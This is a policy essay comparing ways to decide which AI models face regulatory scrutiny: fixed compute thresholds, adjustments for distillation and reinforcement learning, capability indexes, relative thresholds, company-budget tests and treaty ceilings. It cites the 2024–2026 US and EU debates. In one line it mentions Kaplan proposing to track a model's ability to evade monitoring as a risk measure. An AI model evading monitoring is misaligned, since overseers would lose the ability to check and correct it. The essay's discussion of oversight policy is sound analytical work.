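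The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models let developers calculate total compute from the model's design or from their use of hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed reached. This answers the question in Hooker's appendix. The guidelines accept estimates with a 30 percent margin of error. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

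Recital 111 covers distillation only in part, because it counts the compute used to generate the student's training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total. If training on the data takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the student's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the European threshold, even if the teacher took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

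In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos propose closing gaps like this one by having regulators estimate how much compute a developer saved by reusing an existing model and take that into account. They estimate the saving at up to tenfold for distillation and similar methods, which could put the student model in the example over the threshold. They recommend smaller adjustments for developers who enlarge a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch, and larger ones for heavy use of inference-time compute.

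These corrections would make the total a better guide to capability, but it would no longer be a plain count. A developer and a regulator could agree on every operation performed and still disagree about how much compute was saved. Pistillo and Villalobos say that their estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose. California's legislators considered a related idea in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an earlier draft of the vetoed SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform like one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version replaced this test with fixed amounts of compute and money.

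Systems made of several models raise a different problem. Hooker points out that many products pass a request through a series of models, or let agents call each other and outside tools, and she asks whether all their FLOP should count together. The laws set their thresholds for a model, so the natural reading is that each model's FLOP counts separately. Ten models trained separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would then all stay below the European threshold, however well they worked together. Heim and Koessler agree that the boundary between a model and a system is unclear and that regulators need to define it.

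### Whether to count pre-training alone

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute and leave out post-training, which would avoid some of these difficulties. Their first reason was that scaling laws describe the effects of pre-training but not those of fine-tuning. They also thought fine-tuning used too little compute to matter. It usually took about 1 percent as much as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Finally, they thought it would be impractical to recalculate the total, and perhaps repeat the safety tests, each time another company adapted a model.

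Their point about size did not hold for long. In January 2025, Caputo, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pre-training runs just as companies were turning to other methods. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and leading companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the faster rise, but it makes a rule that ignores reinforcement learning hard to defend.

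If a model uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and post-training adds 1 percent, the total stays below the American threshold. If reinforcement learning instead takes as much compute as pre-training did, the total is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. A regulator who counted only pre-training would put both versions below it.

The practical objection has held up better. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and then learns from some of them, so the formula 6ND no longer gives the total training compute. The developer has to count the generated tokens and the tokens used for learning separately. The developer may also resume training after release, so a model can cross the threshold months after customers began using it.

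Pistillo and Villalobos propose a sensible compromise, counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. Other companies could make small adaptations without a new calculation, but a large program of reinforcement learning would count. The exact figure is less convincing, because they chose it after finding that fine-tuning improved performance by about 2 percent, a statistically significant gain, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. Reinforcement learning has since produced much larger gains.

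Kaplan made a similar case against relying on pre-training in his December 2026 discussion of loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技 reported from his page. A threshold that counted only pre-training compute would also miss gains from reinforcement learning.

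Not all of Kaplan's other objections apply to compute. He thinks a company could avoid a limit on loss with little effort by changing its training so that the loss figure looks worse while the model is just as good. A count of operations is harder to manipulate, because a developer using the same methods has to train less to lower it. But a limit on pre-training, whether in loss or in FLOP, would encourage companies to shift their effort to reinforcement learning. They could also use the time spent waiting at the limit to find better training methods, a problem that Lorica notes in his summary of Anthropic's position. Kaplan would therefore track not only loss but also the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

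## What should decide which models are examined

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker when they revised *Training Compute Thresholds* in August 2024, a month after her essay appeared. They granted that she had raised some relevant challenges, but they thought her essay "lacks nuance" about the features of training compute and the purpose of thresholds, and that it described the existing rules inaccurately. The last criticism is only partly fair, because Hooker did not mistake the thresholds for bans and wrote that models above the American and European ones face more reporting and scrutiny.

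### The initial filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should work as an initial filter. It should pick out models for closer examination, and the developer's duties should depend on the results. The cruder a metric is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a compute threshold can justify notifying the regulator, testing the model, and taking some early precautions, as long as the developer may drop those precautions if the tests show they are unnecessary. Anything more burdensome or permanent should depend on a better measure of risk, such as a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do.

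Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, although a user count measures harm no better than FLOP do. Heim and Koessler would also keep most AI rules independent of compute. They think rules for hiring software should deal with bias in hiring, for example, and that copyright and privacy rules should apply to general-purpose models of every size.

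They claim six advantages for compute as the filter's metric. It correlates with risk, costs little to calculate and rises with a developer's budget. Developers can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can check it. They argue that it is also hard to evade, because developers who keep the same methods cannot reduce it without making the model worse.

A fixed threshold protects small developers less as time passes. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, but they cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.

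In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball disputes the claim about circumvention. He argues that compute costs money, so companies try to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to. He contrasts this with American banking rules that depend on how much capital a bank holds. Banks generally want to grow, so few will shrink to avoid the rules. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction matters little to a regulator, who misses a model that falls below the threshold for either reason.

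They concede much of the main point, accepting that every link between compute and risk is imperfect. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and cite Hooker in support. The remaining dispute is whether such a crude proxy is good enough to use as a filter.

Whether a compute threshold should decide which models are examined depends on which mistakes it makes. Imagine a year with 200 new models, three of them dangerous. Twenty models are above the threshold, including two of the dangerous ones. Testers find both and clear the other 18, whose developers have lost some time and money. Nobody tests the third because it is below the threshold, and better tests for the 20 would not find it. Doctors accept a crude screening test that sends many healthy people for a second examination, but not one that often misses the disease. Defending thresholds as a first filter therefore answers the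 complaint that they catch harmless models, but not Hooker's complaint that they miss risky ones.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, but argue that other regulations partly cover them. This argument works better for a specialized biological tool than for a general model like DeepSeek-V3. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. At the end of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. Regulators had had time to adjust by then, but had not changed either the European or the Californian threshold.

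### Hooker's index

Hooker would compare models with one another instead of with a fixed number. Regulators would score them on an index of several measures and give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent each year. The measures should match the risks that worry the government, so if it fears biological weapons, the index should include specialized tests of biological knowledge. Hooker also suggests adding a measure of general performance, such as how people rank a model's answers to open-ended questions, and updating the index as concerns change.

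She does not say how to combine the scores, and a simple average could hide the models that matter most. Suppose one model scores 95 out of 100 on biological weapons, 20 on hacking and 20 on general performance, while another scores 50 on all three. The averages are 45 and 50, so the second ranks higher. Using each model's highest danger score would avoid this, but regulators would then have to decide whether a 70 in biology is as worrying as a 70 in hacking.

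In the imaginary year with 200 releases, a 10 percent rule selects the 20 models with the highest scores. If the 20th model scores 70, the threshold is 70. Now suppose that hobbyists release another 200 trivial models, all with very low scores. The rule then selects 40 of the 400 models, and the threshold drops to the score of the 40th, perhaps 52. Twenty developers get new duties, although neither their models nor the risk to anyone has changed.

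A developer could also push the threshold up. If the company with the top model releases 20 near-copies of it alongside the original 200 models, the rule selects 22 of the 220 releases. The top model and its copies take 21 of those places, leaving one for all other models, so 18 models that regulators would have examined are no longer selected. Officials could count a family of similar models as one release and exclude trivial models from the total, but they would need an easy way to decide which models are trivial. Hooker's own charts use Epoch AI's list of notable models, and a model can qualify for that list by costing more than $1 million to train, so a percentile rule may need a filter much like the compute threshold it is meant to replace.

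Grouping models by type, as Hooker also suggests, has a clearer benefit. If 150 of the 200 models are general-purpose, 30 generate images and 20 work with biological sequences, a 10 percent rule selects 15, three and two from each group respectively. The two biological models are then examined even if they used far too little compute to stand out among the general-purpose ones. But developers would have a reason to choose the group in which their model ranks lowest. Hooker raises this problem when she criticizes the American order's separate threshold for biology.

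Hooker's precedents for dynamic thresholds are sensible, but most are not percentiles. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of the median. That line moves as incomes change, but the share of people below it can still rise or fall. The United States adjusts an exemption for consumer credit with a price index, so the share of exempt transactions can also change. A 10 percent rule would fix the share of models examined, so regulators would examine 20 of 200 models even in a year when none was dangerous, and would miss at least ten dangerous models in a year when there were 30.

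Hooker sees the steady workload as an advantage. Government safety institutes would build up skill by examining some models every year, and the threshold could never be too high to cover any model, as she thought the American one was in 2024. These are good reasons for a regulator to examine a sample of current models, but they do not show that the sample should always be the same share.

The index also has a problem with timing. A developer has no scores until it has a model to test, and nobody can rank a year's models until the year is over. Regulators could apply the previous year's cutoff, but if models improved quickly, far more than 10 percent of the new models would exceed it. Heim and Koessler argue that a filter has to use something easy to measure early, which rules out capability evaluations and, before release, the number of users.

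Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, objects to scoring mainly because of its cost. Someone has to test every model to know which ones are dangerous, and thorough tests are slow and expensive. Large companies could afford them, but for many startups they would be "a death knell". Regulators would catch a few more dangerous models, but this would require thousands of evaluations of harmless ones. Transformer prefers two stages, in which developers test only the models above a compute threshold and restrictions depend on the results.

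This is a strong argument against testing every model for its ability to help with weapons. It is weaker against an index made of ordinary benchmarks, since Hugging Face automatically scored thousands of open models for the leaderboard that Hooker used. Such an index would mostly measure general capability, but it would do so more directly than compute does.

### Between a fixed line and a full index

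One compromise is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, estimated how much would go to training, and divided that amount among models of different sizes using the 2017 to 2023 pattern. When they wrote, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). By contrast, their median forecast for models released within a factor of ten of the largest training run stayed at 14 to 16 a year.

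A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable without requiring anyone to score models. But it rises whenever the largest run grows, while better methods reduce the compute needed for a given dangerous ability. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. If one company increases the record from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold moves from 10^25 to 10^26, and a rival's model trained with 5 × 10^25 is no longer covered, even though it is no safer than before. Kumar and Manning put the largest run of 2023 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so by the time DeepSeek-V3 appeared, the threshold would have been at least 5 × 10^24, and DeepSeek-V3 would have been below it.

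Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. They see reasons to raise it if there is evidence that the models it covers are harmless, or if a growing number of small developers have models that exceed it. A formula tied to the largest training run doesn't account for any of these factors.

Another approach combines compute with capability tests. LawAI, a legal research organization, calls compute an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement, and recommends adding exemptions and tiers of duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the bill that let a developer claim an exemption for a model above the compute threshold if it determined that the model could not cause massive harm and explained its reasoning to a new state office. An exemption like this reduces the burden on harmless models, but a law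 also needs a way to cover dangerous models below the threshold, such as the bill's clause about equal performance or the European Commission's power to designate a model. A regulator could run a few cheap benchmarks on popular models below the threshold and save the expensive tests for those that did unexpectedly well.

A law can also focus on companies. In a 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier rules to developers with certain characteristics, such as a large annual budget for AI research or compute. Many of the duties would concern the company's procedures instead of individual models. Rules about models and uses would remain but play a smaller role.

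A threshold based on a company's budget avoids several of the counting problems. Nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model, and a company cannot escape scrutiny by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning or data generation. It also fits Ball's earlier point about incentives, because a company is less likely to stop growing to stay under a budget threshold than to train more efficiently to stay under a compute threshold. But a budget threshold high enough to spare startups could miss a small company with a very capable model, just as a compute threshold could.

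An invented example shows how the rules differ. Company A spends billions of dollars a year and has done the largest training run so far, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Company B also spends billions, and its model, trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost matches A's. Company C is a startup that trained an ordinary model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Company D is a small laboratory that distilled a very capable model with only 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

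| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Top 10 percent on a capability index | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the index selects D, and only because somebody has already tested D's model.

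### The dispute in California and Washington

Newsom used a version of Hooker's argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He asked whether the law should rely on cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors," as quoted by Transformer. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The duties changed more than the metric. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to take reasonable care against critical harm, while SB 53 relies mainly on publication and reporting. Whatever Newsom's reasons, the result fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude metric should trigger light duties.

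By 2026, the debate in Washington was about where to set the compute threshold. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

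David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October that a draft bill written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On November 30 he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, and that rich companies could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

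The size conditions resolve most of this. Company C in the table would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, even though its model is over the compute threshold. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the bill keeps those conditions, its rules would apply to a small developer only once it became a large one.

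Sacks has a better case about companies that are large but not at the frontier. A software business with $600 million in AI revenue and a modest model of its own, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have the same duties as Anthropic. More companies will reach that position as AI revenue grows and compute gets cheaper. But raising the compute threshold to the level of the largest runs would be a poor remedy, because a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, or even 10^26, would exclude most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. A higher revenue condition would exempt the software business and still cover those models.

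Each side suspects the other's motives. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in August that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier developers, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Critics who wanted stricter rules objected instead to how the draft bill would treat models above the threshold. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, and the evaluators who checked the models would not need a license. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A bill with a well-chosen threshold could still fail if the examination of the models above it is weak.

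### Ceilings in international agreements

Some proposals for international agreements would cap training compute. A treaty drafted by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler's defense of thresholds as a filter does not extend to ceilings, because by their own principle a metric this crude should not decide whether a model may be trained. If a filter catches a harmless model, testers can clear it afterwards. A ceiling bars the developer from training the model at all, so nobody finds out whether it would have been harmless. Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a ceiling, because one trained below the limit would be legal under the treaty.

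The argument for a compute ceiling is that governments that distrust each other need a limit they can check. Heim and Koessler note that outsiders can monitor compute without learning a model's architecture or seeing its training data, and they think this could support verifiable commitments even between states. A capability test requires access to the model, which a government is unlikely to give a rival. It also comes too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building the model. Hooker's percentile rule would not work as a ceiling, because some models are always in the top 10 percent.

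Inspectors would still need better tools than they have now, because today's rules depend on developers' own compute figures. Training methods also keep improving, which lets a developer build a more capable model each year without crossing the ceiling. The institute's draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. That restriction would be much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because a few researchers can test new ideas on a few chips.
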